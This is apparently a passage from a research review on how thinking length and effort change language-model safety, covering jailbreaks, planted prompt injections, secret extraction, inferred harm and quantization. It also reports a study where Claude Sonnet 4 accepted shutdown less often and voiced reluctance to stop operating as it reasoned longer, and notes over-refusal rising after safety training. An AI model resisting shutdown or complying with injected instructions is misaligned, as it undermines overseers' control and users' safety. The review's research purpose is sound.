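Yamaguchi and colleagues studied how much the content of the thinking affects the answer, and which sentences affect it most. They tested the distilled models R1-8B and R1-7B, along with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each of 2,446 prompts, they sampled five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help).

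The answer depended on which chain of thought the model wrote, which suggests it wasn't settled before the thinking began. In R1-8B, the scores for a given prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.212, which fell to 0.108 among answers that shared a chain of thought. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the answer was almost fixed once the thinking was complete.

They then selected 32 prompts for each of two models, R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on which different chains of thought reliably led to different outcomes. They cut each chain after its first sentence, after its second, and so on, and had the model finish the thinking and answer ten times from each point. In R1-8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model would refuse. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

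On the identity-theft prompt, a small change in how the thinking began greatly changed the answers. When R1-8B's thinking began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", its 15 answers had an average score of 0.98. When it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model refused all 15 times. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the same openings to R1-7B, which learned from the same teacher, and got average scores of 1.00 and 0.13. The first opening presents the crime as the model's own problem to solve, and the second presents it as someone else's request. The pattern isn't perfect, since another opening with "I'm trying to figure out" scored only 0.18.

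The fixed sentence that Jiang and colleagues used for brief thinking also mentions a user asking for something. Mentioning the user may have contributed to the improvement in safety, along with the shorter thinking. Testing this would require a sentence of the same length that doesn't mention the user.

The findings of Yamaguchi and colleagues can both be true alongside the apparently conflicting finding by Ri and colleagues that refusals are largely predictable before thinking begins. A prediction can be right for most prompts and still fail for a minority whose outcome depends on the thinking. The probe's balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and compliances equally, was 76% to 88%, so such prompts could exist among its errors. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately picked such prompts for their sentence-by-sentence test, so their results are little evidence of how common these prompts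 are.

The two studies also seem to disagree on GPT-OSS-20B, since Ri and colleagues found consistent answers after only 20% of its thinking. The choice of prompts may again explain this, but so may the method. Ri and colleagues made the model stop thinking and answer, while Yamaguchi and colleagues let it continue. A model could give the same answer every time it is interrupted, yet reach a different answer in some runs if allowed to keep thinking.

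The results on distilled models may not apply to others. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation could teach a model to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't serve the same function. They caution that R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B also differ in size, and that they tested only four models with a single automated judge. Their suggestion would help explain why *SafeChain* found such large effects. A distilled model may have learned to refuse when it answers directly, but to treat every prompt as a problem to work through once it starts thinking.

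The studies agree less on extended thinking. Jiang and colleagues found that it made every distilled model safer, while Ri and colleagues found that it changed little. The studies used different models, but the way they extended thinking may also have mattered. Jiang and colleagues inserted the word "Wait", which prompts a model to reconsider what it has written, whereas Ri and colleagues blocked the closing marker and let the model choose another token.

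### Lost computation and interrupted text

Cutting a chain of thought short reduces the model's computation and makes it answer from unfinished reasoning, which may be an unfamiliar format. The experiments that best separate these two effects use mathematics and science questions.

*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) limited four models to between 10% and 70% of their usual tokens on competition mathematics problems. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems by ordinary reasoning, but 53% when told to answer directly. With 30%, it solved 7% and 47%, respectively. If the limit only reduced computation, some reasoning should have worked at least as well as none. Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished chain of reasoning leaves the model in an inconsistent state, with unresolved premises, and that the model then makes up an ending. Grok 4.1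 was an exception, still solving 83% of the problems by ordinary reasoning with 10% of its usual tokens.

A model that ran out of tokens before stating an answer would also have scored zero, so part of the collapse could come from the token limit rather than from the unfinished text misleading the model.

Models do better with partial thinking when the researcher closes the thinking and then lets them answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) did this at several points in the thinking on mathematics and programming problems, and accuracy mostly rose with the amount of thinking kept. Interrupted models often went on reasoning in the visible answer, which could become up to ten times longer than usual, so a cut can remove less computation than the length of the removed thinking suggests. When the researchers instead asked models to hurry on harder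 problems, some abandoned their thinking at once and gave a wrong answer, which accounted for more than 90% of the new errors.

Researchers can block such leftover reasoning on problems with short answers. In the strictest of their six conditions, Lei and colleagues start the reply with "The answer is" and leave the model only the answer to fill in. This method is hard to use in a test of refusals, because the opening words of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses.

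Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separate the two effects most clearly. They cut off models' thinking at set points and compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without thinking, 60.0% after 512 tokens of thinking, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. Incomplete thinking was better than none at each point, contrary to the results for DeepSeek-V3.2.

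They then replaced the model's unfinished thinking with other text of the same length. Coherent thinking about a different question lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for GPT-OSS-20B. Shuffled or random tokens lowered it less. Because the number of tokens was the same, this shows that the content of the text can harm an answer independently of how much computation the model has had.

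Carlon and colleagues also compared GPT-OSS at different effort settings after the same number of tokens. Its answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate when it finished thinking at low or medium effort than when they cut off its high-effort thinking at the same length. At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of the difference arose because the lower-effort runs had finished and the high-effort runs had not. When both were unfinished, the differences were small and mixed. Cutting off high-effort thinking therefore doesn't closely reproduce low-effort thinking, and a safety result from one may not hold for the other.

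Telling Qwen3-14B about a token limit in advance shortened its thinking by 12% to 17% but made little difference to its accuracy at a given cutoff. Asking it to be concise and reach a usable answer early worked better, raising accuracy on MMLU-Pro at a 512-token cutoff from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of that gain remained when neither run had finished, so the instruction had changed the content of the thinking as well as its length.

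In another test, Carlon and colleagues took unfinished thinking that had led Qwen3-14B to a wrong answer and let the model continue. Between 36% and 56% of the continuations ended with the same wrong answer. More thinking doesn't reliably correct a bad start, which is consistent with what Ri and colleagues found for refusals.

Carlon and colleagues point out that none of their questions involved a safety constraint, but their methods would transfer easily to ones that do. If a model complied more often after 512 tokens of its own unfinished thinking than after an empty thinking block, lost computation couldn't be the reason, because the model did more computation in the unfinished run. Replacing the thinking with text of the same length from another prompt would then show whether the content of the thinking was the cause. The two openings to the identity-theft prompt already come close to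 such a test, since they are about equally long, and R1-8B complied almost every time after one and refused every time after the other.

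## Changing reasoning effort when prompts are adversarial or harm is hidden

Removing the thinking made several models refuse more, but more thinking can also protect a model, mainly when an attacker tries to make it break a clear rule or when it has to work out for itself that a request is harmful. More thinking makes little difference on plainly harmful requests.

### Clear rules and ambiguous requests

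Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much the models reasoned by requesting more or less effort, and they didn't train the models against the attacks. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt. The attacker wrote that part to try to get a particular wrong answer, so it was clear whether an attack had worked.

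For any given strength of attack, the success rate tended toward zero as the models thought more. The same was true in most settings when a model read a web page containing planted instructions. More thinking also helped the models follow unambiguous rules from OpenAI's specification.

It didn't reliably help with misuse requests, such as requests for advice on a crime. An automated attacker with up to 25 attempts usually succeeded within a few, whatever the level of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity. Much of the information has legitimate uses, so an answer can count as harmful to the grader without breaking OpenAI's policies. That is a convenient explanation for a developer, but another of their tests supports it. They selected 60 requests that did violate the policies and combined them with 35 known jailbreaks, and resistance then rose almost steadily with thinking. (Those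 jailbreaks were fixed in advance, whereas the automated attacker could adapt, so ambiguity wasn't the only difference.)

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Requested level of thinking | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
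|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Each percentage is based on 80 prompts, so the 95% interval for the drop from 36% to 19% is roughly 3 to 31 points, and the top three levels are statistically indistinguishable. These figures count only attacks, so they could also be explained by the model becoming more reluctant to answer prompts of any kind.

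A base model continues whatever text it receives, so planted text should sway it easily. If short thinking made o1-mini act like its base model, attacks should have worked best at the smallest budget and less often as the budget grew. The long decline in attack success on the arithmetic tasks fits this prediction, but the rise that sometimes came before it does not. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, attacks mostly failed at the smallest budgets, then succeeded more often, and only later tended toward zero. Zaremba and colleagues believe that at the smallest budgets the model lacked the computation to do what the attacker wanted.

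The free-energy formula can make the attacker's success rate rise and then fall as α increases, but only with three or more possible outcomes. Suppose an agent by default gives the correct answer 2% of the time, the attacker's answer 8% of the time and some other wrong answer 90% of the time, with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. The attacker's success rate is 8% at α = 0, 31% at α = 4 and 7% at α = 10, while the correct answer becomes steadily more likely. The early rise is therefore consistent with the formula, and it suggests that the default on these problems was an ordinary mistake rather than obedience to the attacker.

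Longer thinking on a particular prompt can also be a bad sign. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest thinking than on typical ones. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model gets trapped in unproductive loops, though a difficult prompt could cause both the long thinking and the failure. *D-REX* (2025), a benchmark of deceptive reasoning, reports that attacks succeed more often on models that think longer, but that within a single model, thinking length has no consistent link to attack success.

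More reasoning helps only a little against large numbers of determined attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to violate their policies, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning gave o3-mini a negligible benefit. The competition was held in spring 2025, so its models are now old.

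### Budget forcing in open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated some of this work on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who interrupted models on mathematics problems.) Instead of an effort setting, this robustness study used budget forcing, with limits from 100 to 16,000 thinking tokens. The table gives approximate results for the models highlighted in the paper.

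| What the model had to resist | Model | Resisted at 100 tokens | Resisted at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction planted in its data | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| An attempt to extract a secret from its instructions | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| A harmful request | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |

Most of the other models followed the same pattern. The tests differ in where the model gets the rule it has to follow. For planted instructions and secrets, the prompt states the rule, for example by telling the model not to follow instructions in the data. A model that thinks longer can check the text against that rule. For harmful requests, the model has to rely on its safety training.

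Refusals of harmful requests barely changed when thinking was shortened. I think this is the clearest evidence against the hypothesis in this group of studies, because refusals should have weakened most if short thinking undid safety training. However, even the smallest budget left 100 tokens of thinking, enough for a model to write that a request is dangerous. Wu and colleagues also didn't test the base models.

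A flat line can also mean that a model never used the extra budget. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, found that models at a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of the thinking tokens they were allowed. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped early, which made it think for longer.

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the thinking instead of the answer. With planted instructions, the share of R1-Qwen-14B's thinking that was free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. With harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40 points. Part of the reason is that longer thinking has more chances to include something dangerous, even if the model is no more willing to cause harm. If every token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing something dangerous, the chance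 of at least one such token is 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants a secret or instructions for a crime can read them in the thinking even if the model refuses in its answer. But if the attacker plants an instruction, the model usually has to act on it for the attack to work, and it normally does that in the answer. Some models, however, can call tools while they think. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-Reasoning avoided every unsafe call with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of them with 8,000.

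*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why thinking should matter more for planted instructions than for harmful requests. The study measured how much of the variation in an agent's behavior was already fixed when it read a planted instruction. In one comparison on the same situations, turning thinking on lowered that share by 0.24, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.46, while changing only the sampling settings had almost no effect. An agent that reads a planted instruction has to weigh it against a conflicting one, and it does this partly in its thinking. Ri and colleagues found that thinking seldom changed the outcome on harmful requests, perhaps because those prompts contain no such conflict. But an outcome that thinking can still change isn't necessarily safer, so this finding doesn't by itself predict that more thinking helps.

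### Attacked images

Extra thinking should help only if the model can make sense of its input. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea as the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), that extra computation protects a model more when the attacked input resembles something in its training data. They tested it mainly on images altered to mislead a model, so most of their results concern recognizing objects rather than refusing requests.

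The table shows how often three related models correctly named the object in 200 images, first when answering directly and then when reasoning before answering.

| Model | Training on attacked images | Clean images: direct | With reasoning | Attacked images: direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Some | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
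| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked images, reasoning added 6.5 points for the model with no such training and 11 points for the model with the most. McDonald and colleagues report that only the gains in the two trained models were statistically significant. With 200 images, though, the difference between 6.5 and 11 points could be due to chance.

A stronger test used attacks optimized against each model. McDonald and colleagues repeated a protective instruction in the prompt up to five times. Attacks on Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 then took 63 optimization steps on average, up from 25 without the instruction, while attacks on LLaVA-v1.5 went only from 6 to 7. This is a much bigger gap, but repeating an instruction lengthens the prompt and doesn't make the model reason for longer.

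They also used budget forcing on a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. Thinking for thousands of tokens helped significantly only after they retrained the part of the model that processes images. One attacked image showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of thinking, while the original mentioned it four times, decided it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

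Thinking couldn't recover information that the model had failed to take in. Zaremba and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested o1 with vision on the same images. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time at the lowest level of thinking shown and still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest.

If training on attacked images only gives a model a better default, the theory of bounded rationality suggests that better-prepared models should gain less from extra reasoning. In the earlier example, deliberation helped the agent with the risky default far more than the agent with the safe one, which had little left to gain. But in McDonald and colleagues' experiments, the better-prepared models gained more. The theory could account for this if training also changed the utilities. An agent that misreads an image may misjudge which answer is best, and more deliberation would then make its mistake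 more likely. That would explain the result by failed recognition, not by a return to pretrained behavior.

### Harm that the model has to infer

The most direct evidence on recognition comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models the same 100 harmful aims in two forms. One version stated the harmful request outright, while the other never stated it in any single passage, so the model had to infer it from the whole text. Both versions ended with the same neutral question. Fu and colleagues also varied how much irrelevant text surrounded the important parts, up to 64,000 tokens.

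When the text stated the request, the models' average rate of safe responses fell from 100% with no added text to 95% with 64,000 tokens of it. When the models had to infer the request, the average fell from 55% to 42%. A response counted as unsafe only if an automated judge gave it the highest score for harm, so "safe" includes incomplete and unhelpful answers as well as refusals.

Fu and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's two open models, GPT-oss-120b and GPT-oss-20b, on the requests the models had to infer. For GPT-oss-20b, they also read the model's thinking to classify its unsafe responses.

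| Model and measure | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b, no added text: safe | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens: safe | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| GPT-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens: safe | 7% | 60% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-20b: failed to identify the harm | 72.7% | 21.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-oss-20b: complied despite a warning | 20.3% | 17.7% | 10.0% |

Several details suggest that these apparently very large losses of safety at low effort occur mainly because the models fail to recognize harm, not because they revert to their pretrained prior. The hypothesis about short budgets also predicts such losses.

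At low effort, GPT-oss-20b usually failed to identify the harm in the requests it helped with. Its reasoning averaged 311 characters, compared with 3,884 at high effort. From low to high effort, failures to identify harm fell by about 60 points, while compliance despite a warning fell by about 10. Reversion to the pretrained prior could explain why a model complies with a request it has identified as harmful, but it doesn't explain why the model would stop identifying the harm.

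A general loss of safety training also doesn't easily explain the gap between stated and inferred requests. At standard settings with 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 98% of stated requests but only 37% to 44% of inferred ones. The harmful aims were the same, so if the model had simply become more willing to help with them, it should have done worse on both.

Perhaps the models just couldn't piece the information together. Fu and colleagues checked this with harmless aims presented in the same way, and GPT-oss-20b worked out 95% to 100% of them. Its difficulty was therefore probably not in finding the aim but in judging it to be harmful. That still counts as recognition failure, though of a subtler kind than failing to decode a cipher. (Harmless aims may be easier to piece together, so the comparison is indirect.)

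Safety also varied with the type of inference a request required. At low effort, GPT-oss-120b was generally least safe on requests whose aim took the most inference to work out, and more effort improved safety most on those requests. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model may have to split its limited reasoning between working out the aim and judging it.

Two versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with additional safety training responded safely to 100% of plainly stated harmful requests, compared with 72% for the original model. When the models had to infer the harm, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were still unsafe. Their over-refusal rates on XSTest also rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%.

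Recognition failure may not fully explain the GPT-oss-20b results, because extra effort may also have made the model more likely to refuse after recognizing harm. If we assume that the model recognized the harm whenever it gave a safe response or a warning, it did so in about 27% of cases at low effort and complied anyway in three quarters of those. At high effort, it recognized the harm in 86% of cases and complied in only about an eighth of them.

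Reversion to the pretrained prior or a shifted refusal threshold could explain that change. Alternatively, a model that reasons very little may notice the harm only once it is writing the answer. GPT-oss-20b may also reason too briefly at low effort to recall the safety policies that OpenAI taught it. Fu and colleagues call the analysis of the thinking observational, and they caution that effort could affect a model's style and self-correction as well as its recognition of harm.

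### Trained lengths and coarser weights

A low effort setting or a cut to the thinking can leave a model with fewer tokens than it needs. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained two small models (1.5 and 8 billion parameters) to think for a stated number of tokens. The training rewarded safe responses and penalized thinking that missed the target length, which ranged from 0 to 4,000 tokens. On 60 jailbreak prompts, both models responded safely more often as the target rose from 512 to 3,600 tokens.

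The models were trained at short lengths, so an unfamiliar format can't easily explain why they were less safe at those lengths. The safety reward also applied at every length, so training encouraged safe short answers too. The models may have needed the extra tokens to recognize the jailbreaks, but the study didn't measure over-refusal, so longer thinking might just have made them more cautious.

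The trend seems to contradict *SafeChain*, where distilled models were safest with no thinking. The two findings are compatible if safety is lowest at some intermediate reasoning length. Balaji and colleagues' shortest test allowed 512 tokens, and extended thinking also improved safety in *SafeChain*. The models and their training differ too much to tell whether a single curve would fit both sets of results.

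Balaji and colleagues compared shorter thinking with quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory and time. This comparison can check the theory's assumption that every resource limit acts through the single parameter α. With 4-bit weights and 512 tokens of thinking, safe responses fell from 40% to 10% (from about 24 of the 60 prompts to 6). With 8-bit weights, the loss was 3% to 7%, which is too small to distinguish from chance on 60 prompts.

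Longer thinking can partly offset the effect of lower-precision weights. The smaller model with 8-bit weights and 2,048 tokens of thinking was about as safe as the full-precision version with 1,024 tokens, and took about 19 seconds instead of 15. But 4-bit weights also sharply reduced the model's mathematics and science scores at every thinking length, so the fall in safety could be part of a general loss of ability.

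Unlike a limit on thinking, quantization changes the weights, so it could in principle erase what fine-tuning added. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of quantization as a return to unsafe behavior. It also tests the base models, which most studies of thinking length leave out. The table shows some of the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B. The quantized versions use 4 bits for both the weights and the intermediate values. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

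| Version | Safety benchmark | General tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| Tuned model | 62.6% | 68.0% | 7.2 |
| Tuned, quantized with DuQuant | 51.6% | 62.3% | 9.2 |
| Tuned, quantized with GPTQ | 36.6% | 36.5% | 60.8 |
| Tuned, quantized with their method | 60.1% | 65.5% | 8.4 |

DuQuant's other results count against a return to the base model, even though its safety score alone gives 89% reversion by the measure R. Such a return should have lowered perplexity on ordinary text from 7.2 toward the base model's 6.1. Instead, perplexity rose to 9.2, and the score on general tasks fell well below that of both the base and the tuned model. With GPTQ, the safety score dropped far below the base model's, giving a reversion of more than 200%. All three models that Wee and colleagues quantized with GPTQ scored 36% or 37%, which looks like guessing.

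Wee and colleagues' method, however, pushes the quantized model away from the base model's predictions where those differ most from the tuned model's, and it had the best safety scores of the quantization methods they compared. This suggests that some of the safety loss comes from quantization moving the model back toward the base model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier findings on quantization and safety as mixed, with some work suggesting that moderate quantization may even improve resistance to jailbreaks.

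### Results that reversion does not predict

The table compares the main findings with three of the explanations for a loss of safety. "Open" means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Finding | Reversion | Recognition failure | Shifted refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of plainly harmful requests stays level from 100 to 16,000 tokens | Not predicted | Predicted | Not predicted |
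| Attack success sometimes rises before it falls | Not predicted | Open | Not predicted |
| Extra computation helps most in models trained on attacked images | Not predicted | Predicted | Open |
| GPT-oss-20b misses inferred harm much more often at low effort | Not predicted | Predicted | Open |
| GPT-oss-20b complies more often after noticing harm at low effort | Predicted | Predicted only if it notices too late | Predicted |
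| Models trained to a stated length are safer at longer lengths | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted |

Recognition failure fits the evidence best overall, although no single study here rules out the alternatives. Cutting off a model's thinking puts it in an unfamiliar format, which could explain some of Wu and colleagues' results at 100 tokens. It can't explain the effect of effort settings, because OpenAI trained its models to use those settings.

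A shifted refusal threshold is harder to rule out. GPT-oss may have refused more harmless requests at high effort too, but Fu and colleagues compared effort levels only on harmful requests that the model had to infer. Counting refusals of harmless requests at each effort level would test for this shift, and running the stated harmful requests at low effort would test for reversion to the pretrained prior. Fu and colleagues already have most of the material for both tests.

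## Changing reasoning length when nobody is attacking

According to the theory of bounded rationality, an agent with more resources should do better by its own standards. Along the path of Gibbs solutions, the rate at which expected utility rises with α equals the variance of the utility across the agent's possible choices:

d E[U] / dα = Var(U).

On ordinary questions, where nobody is trying to trick the model, accuracy and safety both sometimes fall as the model thinks for longer. Neither should fall if a thinking budget works like α and training left the model with a U that measures accuracy and safety. A variance is never negative, so more deliberation can't lower the expected value of whatever U measures.

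### Simple questions that longer thinking spoils

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they think longer. They compared reasoning lengths in two ways. In the controlled setup, they combined a keyword such as "think harder" with a token budget, or used the low, medium and high settings on OpenAI's models. In the natural setup, they let the model decide how long to think, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

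In the simplest task, a prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant remark about the probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it thought for longer. When the distraction was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the first version under controlled reasoning budgets and improved on the second.

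DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell most steeply as its responses got longer. With five distractors in the prompt, it was 70% for the shortest responses and 30% for the longest. But this happened only when response length was not controlled, and a response may be long because the reasoning already contains a mistake, so the controlled results are better evidence of how a budget affects accuracy.

In another task, the model predicts a student's grade from a list of habits. Without thinking, Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With more thinking, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Gema and colleagues describe this as a shift away from reasonable priors, so on this task a model does better by staying close to its priors. Adding a few examples of other students' grades to the prompt largely fixed the problem.

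Longer thinking hurt performance on these tasks, but Gema and colleagues designed them to produce that effect, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they thought.

### Statements about shutdown

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about behavior relevant to AI risk. One set, called Survival Instinct, includes questions such as how the model feels about a plan to unplug it in favor of a better assistant. The model picks one of two answers. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71% to 72% for R1.

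With thinking turned off, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question, with answers such as "I don't have a sense of self-preservation or fear of discontinuation". With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop operating but expressed doubt about whether the reluctance was real.

That flat denial reads like something a developer taught the model, whereas pretraining text is full of fictional machines that fear being switched off. If so, the developer's training shaped Sonnet 4's quick answers more than its slower ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis about short budgets predicts. This is a guess about where the answers came from, because Gema and colleagues didn't test base models.

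The Survival Instinct result is also an exception, since most of the other question sets gave flat or noisy results. Gema and colleagues focused on it because its trends were clearest. On some questions about accepting changes to their goals, several models gave fewer safe answers with reasoning than without it, but longer reasoning made little further difference. A model's stated preference about shutdown is also weak evidence of what it would do to avoid being shut down.

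### Reasoning habits that raise harmful compliance

The content of the thinking can matter more than its length. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, use the term reasoning-induced misalignment for cases where better reasoning comes with more harmful compliance. They sent models 300 harmful requests, and four Qwen3 models complied more often with thinking on, like most of the models that Ri and colleagues tested. Yan and colleagues then looked for habits in the thinking that might explain it. They picked out three, which they call effort-minimizing:

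- In confirmatory reasoning, the model looks for support for its first answer instead of re-examining it.
- In heuristic reliance, it goes with a familiar option or a convenient interpretation.
- In instruction deviation, it settles for doing part of what the user asked.

Averaged over eight models, harmful compliance was roughly 10 points higher when the researchers started a model's thinking with a sentence announcing one of these habits than when they steered the model away from them. One such sentence, about the model seeking simple confirmation "to solve the request", implies that the model will help, which could raise compliance by itself.

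The training experiments are more convincing. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the eight models on mathematics, with no harmful examples, and measured how much their compliance with harmful requests changed.

| Training data | Average change in harmful compliance (points) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic without written reasoning | +0.9 |
| MATH500 problems with written solutions | +1.0 |
| GSM8K word problems with written solutions | +5 |
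| Similar problems where the model only copies text | −0.05 |
| GSM8K with long reasoning, habits edited out | +1.8 |
| GSM8K with long reasoning, habits edited in | +14.9 |

The reasoning in the last two rows was similar in length, so length can't explain the gap. With the habits edited out, five of the eight models became safer than before, but Mixtral-8x7B got 29 points worse, which is the main reason the average is positive.

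To explain why mathematics training should affect refusals, Yan and colleagues looked for the neurons that were most active when a model refused. Switching these neurons off raised harmful compliance by 13 points on average, whereas switching off random neurons lowered it by 2. Switching off the refusal neurons also cut mathematics accuracy by 18 points, compared with 7 for random neurons. Refusal and mathematical ability therefore seem to share neurons, so training one could damage the other.

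They then followed four models through training and measured how much activity in these neurons fell on harmful requests while rising on mathematics. This measure's correlation with the rise in harmful compliance averaged 0.65. The correlation between that rise and KL divergence from the model before mathematics training averaged 0.23, ranging from 0.89 in one model to −0.80 in another. The loss of safety was therefore more closely related to which neurons had changed than to how much the model's outputs had changed overall. These correlations are rough because the researchers collected only eight checkpoints and took all the harmful requests from one dataset.

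A model can write a thousand tokens of confirmatory reasoning, so these "effort-minimizing" habits don't necessarily come from a shortage of resources, as the name suggests. Measuring length in tokens doesn't distinguish confirmatory reasoning from other reasoning of the same length.

### Thinking while the world moves

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents in a simulated city, where they make deliveries on foot. They use camera images to choose one short move, turn or wait at a time. Pedestrians and vehicles keep moving while the model thinks, so an agent can be hit before it has decided what to do, just as Ortega and Braun's antelope would be caught if it stopped to compare every escape route.

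The table gives average collisions per trip over 36 crowded routes. The number in brackets is how many happened while the agent was acting, and the rest happened while it was thinking.

| Model | Lower effort | Middle effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.2 (24.3) | 20.9 (8.9) | 46.6 (1.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.3 (6.0) | 18.9 (5.4) | 64.9 (4.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8 (7.5) | 28.2 (3.6) | 31.5 (2.5) |
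| Grok 4.6 | 37.8 (9.7) | 78.4 (5.8) | 90.1 (2.2) |
| Inkling | 29.8 (12.4) | 36.6 (2.4) | 49.4 (5.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.2 (4.5) | 71.0 (7.6) | 80.5 (5.6) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.0 (3.3) | 29.8 (8.0) | 51.8 (17.0) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.6 (2.7) | 33.0 (5.5) | 81.2 (8.2) |

(The simulator can count one long contact several times, so 90 collisions doesn't mean 90 pedestrians.)

Raising effort has two opposing effects, so collisions don't consistently rise or fall. More effort can improve each decision, and Sonnet, Fable, Sol and Grok all had fewer collisions while acting as effort rose. But it also leaves the agent standing in the street for longer while it thinks. At low effort, Fable made about 114 decisions per trip at 2.8 seconds each. At middle effort it made half as many at 5.8 seconds each, so it spent about five and a half minutes thinking in both cases. At the highest setting,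 each decision took 52 seconds, or about 45 minutes per trip, and Fable's collisions while thinking rose from 14 to 61.

Astra and Gemini also hit more things while acting at higher effort. They may not have judged worse, because the image they based their decision on was out of date after they had thought for a long time. When Xu and colleagues froze the city while the models thought at their default effort, average collisions fell from 40.7 to 3.3 per trip. They didn't run the frozen version at other effort levels, which would have shown whether the decisions themselves got better or worse.

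The basic formula assumes that the utility of each action stays fixed while the agent deliberates. If delay does harm, a moderate amount of thinking can easily be best, and an agent can become less safe at high reasoning effort even when its safety training is intact.

### Honesty, moral choices and flattery

Longer thinking seems to make models more honest. In *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), models from three open families chose between an honest and a deceptive option. In one dilemma, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models either answered at once or first deliberated for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. They favored honesty about 80% of the time when answering at once, and generally more often the longer they deliberated. Thinking also increased honesty in Gemini 3 Flash,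 but the level of thinking effort made almost no difference.

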